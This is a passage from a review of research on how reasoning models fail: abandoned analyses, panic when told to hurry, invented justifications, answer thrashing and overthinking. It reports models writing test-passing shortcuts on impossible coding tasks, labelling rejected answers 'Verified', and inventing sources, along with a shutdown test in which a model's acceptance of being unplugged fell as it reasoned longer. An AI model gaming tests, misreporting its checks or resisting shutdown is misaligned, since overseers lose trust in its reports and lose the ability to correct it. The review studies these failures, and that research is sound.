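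So backtracking doesn't always indicate failure. The studies disagree partly because a search for words like "wait" also picks up hesitations and needless re-checks, whereas Nyandwi and colleagues counted actual revisions. Their estimate may be too favorable, because the model that labeled the traces had access to the correct answer and may have been more likely to label a revision a correction when it turned out well. The benefit also shrank with model size in one family of image models, from 30 points in the smallest to 6 in the largest.

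*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason through internal states instead of written text. These models changed their leading answer on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of the changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance.

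Most reflection in ordinary reasoning models does not change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of reflections after a first answer confirmed that answer, and that models reflected more on easier problems. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), R1's checks after an initial answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reported a somewhat more favorable result, with 30% to 40% of reflections judged valid.

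A high rate of confirmation isn't bad in itself, because a perfect checker would also confirm most answers if most were right. It is more useful to know how many wrong answers a model corrects and how many right ones it spoils. *AhaPro* reports both for newer models by comparing the first and last answers in each trace:

| Model | First answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final answer right |
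|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |

Revision helped every model, and more than tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, but it left about nine in ten wrong answers uncorrected. The zeros are weak evidence that a model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, since GPT-5.6 Sol had at most 18 right first answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, so at those rates revision would lower its accuracy on any set of puzzles where it first got more than about half right.

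A second attempt can also repeat the first mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions that followed certain rules. When a question failed, the model reflected on the failure and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Among the second attempts that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as before, though chance alone would have produced 75% because a few kinds of failure were so common. Asking for another attempt without reflection worked about as well as most kinds of reflection, so much of the improvement probably came from having a second try.

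Reflection may also help in ways other than correcting answers. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that models with reflective habits were less likely to get stuck in repetition on complex problems. Hu and colleagues cite work in which training on reflective traces made a model's first answer more accurate. They also cite evidence that models need training examples with more backtracking for problems with many possible paths. Removing every apparently useless "wait" from the training data could therefore make a model's first answers less accurate.

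## Breaking off the analysis and committing to an unexamined answer

Most premature switches waste tokens but don't make the model's answer wrong. Kotov's player would likewise have lost little but time by going back and forth between the rook and the knight if he had ended the half hour with a sensible move, but he played the unexamined bishop move instead. Reasoning models can make the same mistake, called impulsive commitment, by ending a long trace with a choice that the preceding analysis doesn't support.

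It can do this in three ways. Suppose a model playing chess has found that moves A and B each lose a piece:

| Ending | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Choice never analyzed | Plays C, which it has hardly mentioned before |
| Choice its own analysis rejected | Plays A, although it has found that A loses a piece |
| Guess with a made-up justification | Plays C and writes that C wins by force, without having worked out a line |

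The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Move C may be good, and a short check would help show whether it is. Until then, C can look better than A and B just because the model hasn't looked for its flaws. A model that plays A doesn't need another check; it only has to act on the result it already has. A made-up justification is worst for users because it makes the answer look as if the model had worked it out.

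### Telling a model to hurry

The most careful measurements come from models under outside pressure. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted open models partway through mathematics and programming problems. They let a model write its full reasoning trace, then cut the trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted a message, and had the model continue from there. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

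A hard interrupt ends a model's reasoning early, so it must answer from what it has worked out so far. In nearly every test, answers were more accurate the later the interrupt came. The exceptions involved Magistral, which did slightly better on programming problems when interrupted late than when allowed to finish reasoning. Models can therefore still use the reasoning they completed before an abrupt interrupt.

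How much accuracy a model loses to a hard interrupt depends on the problem. When the researchers sorted AIME problems by the length of the full trace, they found that cutting the trace short lowered accuracy mainly on problems with mid-length traces. It had almost no effect on those with the shortest traces and made little difference on those with the longest, which the models mostly got wrong anyway.

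After an early hard interrupt on a difficult problem, though, the final answer was sometimes ten times its usual length because the model kept reasoning inside it. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one programming answer, the model filled its code with comments as it tried to work out when a road in a network is essential, and at one point wrote that it was "stuck again".

In a stricter version, the researchers also wrote the start of the final answer for the model. This made its mathematics answers shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming, where the model moved its reasoning into the code comments. Because of leakage, accuracy after an early cut overstates how much the model had worked out by that point, and studies that count only the tokens in the trace miss the extra reasoning.

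Leakage also produced a clear example of an unexamined answer. In one question, Chris is 4, Ben is "two times older" than Chris, and Caroline is "three times older" than Ben. After an early cut, the small model Qwen3-1.7B put 12 in the answer box before calculating anyone's age. It then worked through the ages step by step and ended with 24.

A soft interrupt lets the model keep reasoning but adds a request to hurry. The researchers wrote the request in the model's own voice, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that the model would finish promptly. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems, but it fell by up to 30% on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, largely because some models stopped reasoning almost at once.

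Wu and colleagues call this panic and define it as closing the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context. The context is the text a model can take into account, so if there is room for another 100,000 tokens, panic means stopping within 1,000. They attribute up to 80% of the lost performance to panic in one passage, and over 90% of the new errors in another. For GPT-OSS-20B, the panic rate depended on when the request came:

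| Share of the trace written before the request | Panic rate, AIME | Panic rate, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The 1% cutoff is arbitrary but has little effect on the AIME result. At the 30% point, the rate was 30.0% with a cutoff of 0.5% and 30.5% with a cutoff of 2%, so the model either stopped almost immediately or continued for much longer. The researchers' hand labels for 50 samples agreed with the measure in 90% of cases. The AIME rate falls toward the end of the trace, whereas it would rise if the measure mainly picked up models that were about to finish anyway.

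GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3-8B panicked on only 3.8% of AIME attempts at the 30% point, but the rate rose to 13.1% when the researchers had it reason in very short notes.

### What the panic rate measures

The word "panic" suggests more than the experiment shows. The instructions were to speed up and answer as soon as possible, and the inserted text had the model promise to do so. A model that stops at once is following those words literally. Dropping a calculation that needed only a little longer may still be a mistake, but the request didn't specify how long the user would wait.

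The study's example of panic also differs from Kotov's story. It is a math problem in which Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10 and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize by matching at least two numbers and the grand prize by matching all four. The task is to find the chance that Jen won the grand prize given that she won a prize, write it as a fraction m/n, and give m + n. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize and one of those wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1/115 and the answer is 116.

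GPT-OSS had found the correct count of 115 and was double-checking it when the request arrived. It dropped the check and wrote out the solution again with the same count, but made an error in the final division, getting 1/105 instead of 1/115, and so answered 106. Although the model broke off its analysis, its answer was still based on that analysis and was wrong because of the division error.

The panic rate measures how often a model stops abruptly. To measure how often it commits to an answer it hasn't examined, researchers would have to compare each answer with the reasoning trace before it. The rates also don't measure how often models break off their analysis when nobody asks them to hurry.

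Closed models are harder to test because their interfaces don't let outsiders edit a reasoning trace midway. The researchers turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's built-in reasoning and had the model write its thoughts as part of its answer. Panic also appeared in this mode, but the model is much weaker this way than in normal use.

Models can also continue with their original reasoning when they should change it. When Wu and colleagues inserted a correction to the problem instead of a request for speed, accuracy fell by up to 60% if the correction came late. Often the model's reasoning expressed doubt about the correction and continued as before. In one case, Qwen3-8B rejected another approach to a coloring problem as too complex and gave its earlier result of 82, although the right answer was 371. Adding a sentence that confirmed the correction, again in the model's voice, fixed this failure on the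 two easier mathematics tests but not on AIME or in programming.

### Breaking off without outside pressure

Models sometimes abandon an analysis without being told to hurry. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* sorts 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces into 17 kinds, including educated guesses and appeals to similar problems. On average, both came later in traces that ended in a wrong answer than in those that ended in a correct one. On a scale from 0 at the start of a trace to 1 at the end, guesses had an average position of 0.47 in failed traces and 0.35 in successful ones, while appeals to similar problems averaged 0.48 and 0.40.

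In one trace, R1 was counting the ways to fill a number grid with three rows and nine columns. At step 244 it cited a formula from "references I found" and accepted it for the moment. Eight steps later it wrote "Given the time I've spent and the references I recall" and settled on 47, which was wrong.

This closely resembles Kotov's player glancing at the clock, except that R1 has no clock, and the time it has spent is not evidence for 47. R1 wasn't looking anything up either, so at best it remembered the formula. Its answer is therefore a guess, but unlike Kotov's player, who offers no justification, R1 made one up.

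The averages are weaker evidence of impulsive commitment than this example. Problems that a model fails are usually harder, and on a hard problem it makes sense to try exact methods first and guess only when they don't work. A late guess may therefore indicate that the attempt is already failing, an interpretation the study also suggests. The average position of 0.47 is also near the middle of the trace rather than the end. The pattern also appeared in programming traces but was weaker in a newer model, MiniMax-M2.

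The study also found that models often started over without working out why their last attempt had failed. The researchers took 62 cases in which R1 or another open model, QwQ, hadn't corrected a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error and adjust its strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 right. The researchers report no comparison with an ordinary retry, so some of this gain may come from having another try. In real use, nobody would know in advance which answers needed the extra prompt.

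### Answers with made-up support

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied what models do with problems that are too hard for them. They used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines between three and eight given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. More numbers make a puzzle harder to solve, but a proposed solution is always easy to check. The failures fell into three patterns:

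| Pattern | What the model does | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specious reasoning | Gives a solution that looks sound but contains an error | 57–68%, depending on difficulty |
| Endless generation | Keeps proposing new attempts | 30–40% |
| Repetition | Goes through the same steps in a loop | 13%, falling to 2% on harder puzzles |

In two cases, a model guessed an answer and made up a justification for it. In the first, it had to reach 275. After more than 50 failed attempts, it gave an expression that equals 280 and wrote that it equaled 275. In the second, it used the number 6 twice, then wrote, as a supposed check, that it had used every number only once.

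Another model presented an answer under the heading "Final Correct Expression (Verified)" even though its own check had already rejected that answer. Immediately afterward, it wrote that the result still wasn't the target.

The 57–68% figure probably overstates how often models invent support, because the specious category also includes ordinary arithmetic slips. Endless traces don't involve an impulsive choice. One of them reached a 32,000-token limit in the middle of another attempt. Still, as the puzzles got harder, the models looped less and produced more answers that looked like solutions.

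Unless invited to give up, four of the five models that Guan and colleagues tested never said they could not solve a puzzle, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed signs of doing so in under 1% of cases. Explicitly inviting the models to give up helped only somewhat. With that invitation, Qwen3-32B still answered puzzles it usually got wrong in 20% of its responses, and it refused puzzles it usually solved in 3.4%.

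### Why training can favor a guess

The chess player Kotov describes has to move, but a model can say that it hasn't found the answer. Training often gives it no reason to do so, because under an accuracy reward like R1's, even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than admitting failure.

Guan and colleagues changed the reward to +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is then

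p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is better than declining only if *p* is above 50%.

The new reward alone wasn't enough for Qwen3-8B. Before training, 65.5% of its failures on the puzzles were wrong answers and the rest were refusals. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which treated refusals and wrong answers alike, raised that share to 99%, and training with the new reward alone raised it just as high. The model refused so rarely that training had almost no refusals to reinforce.

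The researchers created training examples from failed attempts by replacing the final answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model had tried. After training that also included these examples, wrong answers made up only 7% of failures, while accuracy stayed about the same (61.0%, compared with 59.7% at the start). On Sudoku, which wasn't part of the training, wrong answers fell from 89% to 43% of failures.

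How often a model makes up an answer depends heavily on what its training rewards. But a model trained to decline more readily may also give up on problems it could have solved. Qwen3-14B got 50.8% of the Sudoku puzzles right before this training and 44.9% after it. Declining also doesn't mean that a problem is impossible. The retrained model gave up on a Countdown puzzle with the target 151, although a solution exists.

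### Playing a move the analysis has refuted

*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) gives models written advice against this mistake in chess. The researchers had a stronger and a weaker model solve the same Lichess puzzles. Another model compared their traces, and a further step turned the differences into advice for the weaker model. The models solving the puzzles had tools that listed facts about a position, such as undefended pieces, but no chess engine to search for moves.

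The advice for the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is not to play a move that its own analysis has shown to lose material. Once the model finds a concrete refutation, it should reject the move and check a different one. It may return to the refuted move only to test the exact line with a tool, not to repeat the same argument in search of a different conclusion.

This is close to Kotov's rule of analyzing each candidate only once, but it allows returning to a candidate when that could bring new evidence. This exception partly answers grandmasters' objection to Kotov.

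Another rule treats a repeated sentence as a sign of an endless loop. The model should then stop mid-thought and either use a tool or play a move. Using a tool seems sensible, but playing a move could lead to the kind of unexamined choice that ends Kotov's story, unless the model has already checked the move.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved an average of 39.0% of the puzzles with advice produced this way, up from 24.8% without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the stronger model in the comparison, solved 41.0%. Yuan and colleagues tested the advice as a whole, so the gain doesn't show that the warning about refuted moves helped. The instructions required concrete evidence from the traces for every lesson, so the mistake probably occurred, but it's unclear how often.

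### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stranger case of choosing a rejected answer, observed during training. In "answer thrashing", the model alternates between two answers in increasingly agitated text. In one transcript, it repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² but kept writing 48. The transcript includes the line "I keep writing 48 by accident" and a suggestion that a demon had possessed the model. The final response derived 24 correctly but put 48 in the answer box.

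The likely cause is a mistake in the answer key. The correct area is 24, but the key listed 48, so training rewarded the model for giving the wrong answer. This reward makes the model more likely to answer 48 on this problem without giving it a valid way to derive that answer.

Anthropic also found evidence of this inside the model. Its researchers traced the answer to a feature (a pattern of internal activity linked to a particular concept or behavior) that promotes writing "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the question. They also used a tool that translates internal activity into text, and its output described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48.

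The model apparently had the wrong answer before it began to reason, and its reasoning couldn't displace it, so long deliberation didn't cause the error. The model also didn't jump to an unexamined third option. The ending is more like Tisdall's game in Reykjavik, where he played a rook sacrifice he had never managed to make work.

R1 also reconsidered answers that conflicted with a quick guess, but on the "strawberry" question it still had a chance of choosing the answer it had worked out. In this case, training had directly strengthened the wrong answer. Anthropic didn't see distressed behavior of this kind in ordinary trial use and doesn't expect it to arise often outside training.

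### An internal pattern that rises with failure

Anthropic also found that a feature representing panic and anxiety was active in the thrashing transcripts. It appeared in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many long traces with no outward sign of distress. This is a different kind of "panic" from the abrupt stopping that Wu and colleagues measured, and neither group tested whether the two occur together.

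An active feature may have no effect on what a model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether patterns linked to emotions affect the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its average internal activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all emotions to isolate a pattern specific to each one.

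These patterns responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. When the researchers changed only the number in the message, raising the dose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

Anthropic's summary of the study *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes coding tasks that had no legitimate solution. In one, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After more failures, it wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists. The shortcut passed the tests but wouldn't work for lists in general.

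The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt. It grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the shortcut passed the tests. In a separate coding session, the pattern became active when the model noticed it was using up its token budget.

The researchers tested whether the pattern influenced the cheating by adding it to the model's internal activity while the model worked, a technique called steering. Steering with "desperate" made cheating more common across a set of similar tasks, and steering with "calm" made it less common.

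When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the model cheated more and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. Someone checking a trace for agitated language would miss those cases.

### What steering shows about cause and feeling

Steering changed the "desperate" pattern while the type of task stayed the same, so it provides good evidence that the pattern can cause cheating in Sonnet 4.5. It provides weaker evidence about how much the pattern matters without steering, when the pattern may be fainter and other causes may contribute.

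*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a follow-up on the small model Gemma-2-2B, shows why this caution is necessary. Steering with a mixture of "calm" and "confident" moved the cheating rate between 4% and 44%, but suppressing an internal signal that predicted cheating didn't reduce the cheating. A signal can therefore help predict a behavior that doesn't depend on it.

Researchers outside Anthropic also can't easily repeat the original experiment. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which looks for similar patterns in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, points out that Anthropic studied a single model with closed weights and didn't release its code.

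The cheating also differs from the bishop move in Kotov's story because the model examined its shortcut closely enough to work out why it would pass the tests. The study is therefore evidence that repeated failure can push a model toward a worse way of finishing, but not that it makes the model choose without examining its answer. Researchers could test for that by steering a model with "desperate" on problems it can solve and seeing whether it drops sound reasoning sooner.

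These experiments also don't settle whether the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the patterns don't imply any subjective experience. They use the term "functional emotions" for behavior that is modeled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and driven by internal patterns of this kind. They also found no evidence of a lasting mood in the model's activity. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write.

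Anthropic suggests that the model learned these patterns largely from human writing, where desperate characters make different choices from calm ones. A trace full of failed attempts could then lead a model to continue as a desperate person might, whether or not it feels anything.

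## Settling more firmly on a wrong answer

A model that fixates keeps analyzing and grows more confident in a wrong answer, whereas one that commits impulsively cuts its analysis short. Suppose someone asks when a little-known scientist won a prize. A fixated model starts with "maybe 2005", supports it with a ceremony that never took place, and ends up confident in that year. An impulsive model writes 2005 after several failed attempts to recall the date, without building an argument for it.

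A model can become fixated through lock-in, where it adopts a wrong idea early and its later reasoning only supports that idea. Similarly, chess players who had found a familiar checkmate kept looking at the same squares. A model can also drift from the question to details that don't matter. Drift doesn't always make the model more confident, so it isn't always fixation in the strict sense, but the model still keeps reasoning without getting closer to the answer.

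### Counting two pieces of fruit

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They found no such effect on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so they built tasks to produce it.

The simplest task is a counting question with a distraction in the middle. In one example, the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The model has to say how many fruits there are, and the answer to every question of this type is 2. Another version replaces the probabilities with snippets of Python code. The researchers wrote 2,500 questions of each kind, with one to five distractions.

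They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the instructed set-up, they gave the model a token budget and told it how hard to think. For OpenAI's models, they used the effort setting instead. In the natural set-up, they didn't mention a budget. They ran each question five times, ranked the five traces by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

Comparing runs in which the model was told how hard to think is fairer than comparing runs that varied in length on their own, since a model that got stuck for some other reason may both think longer and answer wrongly. But telling a model to think very hard may suggest that there is more to the question than there is.

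Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning. With mathematical distractions, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its traces grew, in both set-ups. With code distractions, it fell to about 80% in the instructed set-up. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural set-up, so runs that got stuck could explain much of the drop. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the mathematical version, perhaps partly because it wrote less, and rose with more reasoning effort on the code version.

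In the traces, models began with the distractions, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions and gave a wrong answer. They tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This probably helps on competition problems, which seldom contain useless numbers.

OpenAI's o3 had a different weakness. The researchers wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles, such as one that mentions the chance of two people in a room sharing a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. When o3 recognized the puzzle, it tended to apply the complicated solution it had learned. Adding distractions made it more accurate, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize. The error looks more like lock-in than drift, because o3 makes it when it first reads the question.

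### Grades, logic puzzles and a question about being unplugged

The other tasks are less artificial. In one, a model is given a real student's stress level and habits, such as hours of study and sleep, and predicts the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely corrected this.

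In another task, models solved 200 logic puzzles in which clues link people to positions, jobs and so on. A typical question is which position the designer is in. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tested too many possibilities and kept doubting deductions they had already made.

| Task and set-up | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
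|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractions, instructed | Falls | Stable | No severe fall |
| Counting, mathematical distractions, natural | Falls | Falls slightly | Falls sharply |
| Counting, code distractions, instructed | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Counting, code distractions, natural | Falls less | Mixed | Little change |
| Grades without examples, instructed | Falls | Noisy or flat | Partly falls |
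| Logic puzzles, instructed | Rises, falls, recovers | Mostly noisy | Falls |
| Logic puzzles, natural | Falls | Falls | Falls most |

The table shows how performance changed as reasoning grew longer. On the puzzles, performance declined more consistently when models chose how long to reason than when they were given a budget. Gema and colleagues suggest that models manage their thinking worse without a budget, but runs that got stuck could also explain the difference. Opus 4's result on the counting questions is the best evidence of harm because it appears in both set-ups.

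The last group of tasks concerns risks from advanced AI. In one, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, and has to say whether it is okay with that. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers accepting being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for R1. Results on most of the other risk questions were flat or noisy.

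Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 usually denied having any feelings about ceasing to exist. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, while questioning whether this reluctance was real or simulated. This change isn't fixation on an error, because the answers aren't right or wrong in the way a count of fruit is. But it does show that a safety test run at only one reasoning length can miss how a model answers at another.

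### More realistic distractions and newer models

People often paste irrelevant documents and old conversations into their prompts, though they rarely plant riddles there. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added such material to 11 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they added misleading passages written to resemble the question. That drop measures the effect of distraction regardless of reasoning length, but they also found that accuracy declined as reasoning traces grew longer. More distractions made the models less certain of their answers, so in these tests drift confused the models rather than making them more confident.

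Both studies used models from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the counting, grades and puzzle tasks on the leading models of 2026. The closest newer test is *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), in which reference texts contain stray instructions that a model should ignore. Turning on reasoning made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) do worse on this test, and only larger models benefited. If the same holds for planted riddles, the strongest current models may no longer have the problem.

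On other tasks, recent models often improve much more with greater effort. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgment of agents that run experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but scored low. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used logic problems about which objects are in front of or behind others, and found that GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 points from no reasoning to low effort. On the longest chains of statements, the model at high effort got 94% right in the original wording but only 65% in an equivalent wording, so thinking longer doesn't make a model reliable on every version of a problem.

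Sometimes extra effort makes little difference. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at low effort and 94.6% at its highest setting on a test of word meanings. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found some declines on words such as "here" or "you", whose meaning depends on the context. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest effort, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each did worse at one step up in effort. Among so many comparisons, a few dips could easily be chance, so they are much weaker evidence than Opus 4's steady decline on questions it could answer without thinking.

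### From "I don't know" to a made-up fact

Lock-in is easiest to see in questions of fact, where a model either recalls the answer or doesn't. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The models couldn't look anything up. The researchers told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say they didn't know.

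On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a little reasoning helped. GPT-5 got 20.1% right with almost no reasoning and 41.4% at low effort, and its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Above low effort, most models gained little or no accuracy. Between low and high effort, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B. About GPT-OSS-20B's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

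In one case, the model had to say when a researcher received an honor from AAAI, a scientific society for AI. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", then said it could check the researcher's CV, though it had no way to do so. It also cited a list of fellows on the society's website. By the end it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. It had treated invented sources as confirmation of its guess. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs.

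They also report that the wrong answer appears earlier in GPT-OSS-20B's traces at high effort, 17% of the way through on average instead of 46%. A larger part of the trace therefore came after the answer appeared, and the researchers found that the model kept repeating it. But the percentages don't show that the model settled on an answer sooner, because the traces were more than eight times as long at high effort. If that also holds for the traces with wrong answers, the model wrote about three times as many tokens before first naming the wrong answer.

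A model may also answer more often for reasons other than growing confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained when it ran out of budget at its lowest setting, then answered wrongly once it had enough budget to finish. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA instead fell by 4.4 points at higher effort. It declined to answer in 93% of the cases where it avoided an earlier error. Longer thinking thus changed how often these models answered much more than it changed their knowledge, and the direction depended on the model.

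Models can also accept facts that the user made up. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) includes 25 prompts about documents that don't exist. R1 passed none of them by default and all of them with instructions on how to handle such questions. The scores cover only responses within 1,000 tokens, so R1 may have failed some prompts by writing too much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 96% without instructions, which suggests that reasoning models can avoid accepting an invented document as real.

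### Why thinking can't recover a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. Consider facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. If the model learned nothing about the birthday in training, generating more text can't supply it, because all the text comes from the same model. In symbols,

I(truth; answer) ≤ I(truth; model)

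where I measures how much one thing reveals about the other. If there are *m* equally likely answers, it follows that

chance of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − [I(truth; model) + log 2] / log *m*

For a birthday with 365 possible dates and a model that knows nothing about it, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but it holds however long the model thinks. It also doesn't predict fixation, because a model that knows nothing could say that it doesn't know.

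More thinking can help if the model has relevant information but hasn't put it together yet, which probably explains GPT-5's large gain from its first few hundred tokens. But a model can fail to extract the information it needs from an image, so, as with a missing fact, it has little to reason about. This happened in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), where raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum made each visual question nearly a hundred times as expensive but increased accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

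### Does confidence rise as a model reasons?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a general account of lock-in in which the first few tokens of a trace commit the model to a hypothesis. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the model tends to write things that agree with the hypothesis. It then treats this agreement as evidence, and its confidence rises whether or not the hypothesis is true. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. They predict that some reasoning improves calibration but that too much makes it worse.

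To test this, they gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason, and asked for its confidence in each answer:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Work step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
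| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

The confidence column, which is the sum of the other two, shows that the model was almost certain before it reasoned, so its confidence could hardly rise. Overconfidence was lowest with the most reasoning, the opposite of the prediction. Each row has only about 40 to 50 usable responses, so the one reversal, between two or three sentences and step-by-step work, amounts to three or four answers.

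Hiremath and Hiremath base their case mainly on another measure, expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps. Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another when calculating the overall gap, but not when calculating this average, so the average can't be smaller than the overall gap. For the longest reasoning, they report an error of 0.015 and an overall gap of 0.245, which can't both be right for the same answers. Even if the reported errors are correct, they don't follow the predicted curve, because calibration was worst with brief reasoning and best with the longest.

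These data therefore don't support the claim that longer reasoning makes models more overconfident. They do include an example of a persistent error. When told that all A are B and all B are C, the model concluded with full confidence that all C are A, both without reasoning and after a few sentences of it. But the proposed explanation, that the first hypothesis is nearly final, doesn't fit a model whose accuracy rose from 46% to 74%.

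A weaker version of this claim is more plausible. Deleting a failed line of reasoning from R1's traces made its later reasoning more accurate, so early mistakes do seem to affect what follows, even if the model can often recover. Confidence doesn't always rise, either. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) shows a trace in which the model's confidence rose and fell while its answer, which was correct, never changed. The paper reports that reasoning models express their confidence better, while Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, argue that too much reasoning harms calibration. Both could be true if moderate reasoning helps and excessive reasoning hurts, but Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment can't show that.

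### Why the remedies differ

Stopping sooner helps against drift because the model often has the right answer before it moves away from it. Opus 4 needed almost no reasoning to count two fruits. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six open models were 5.6 to 13.4 points less accurate at the end of their traces than at the best point, which is known only in hindsight.

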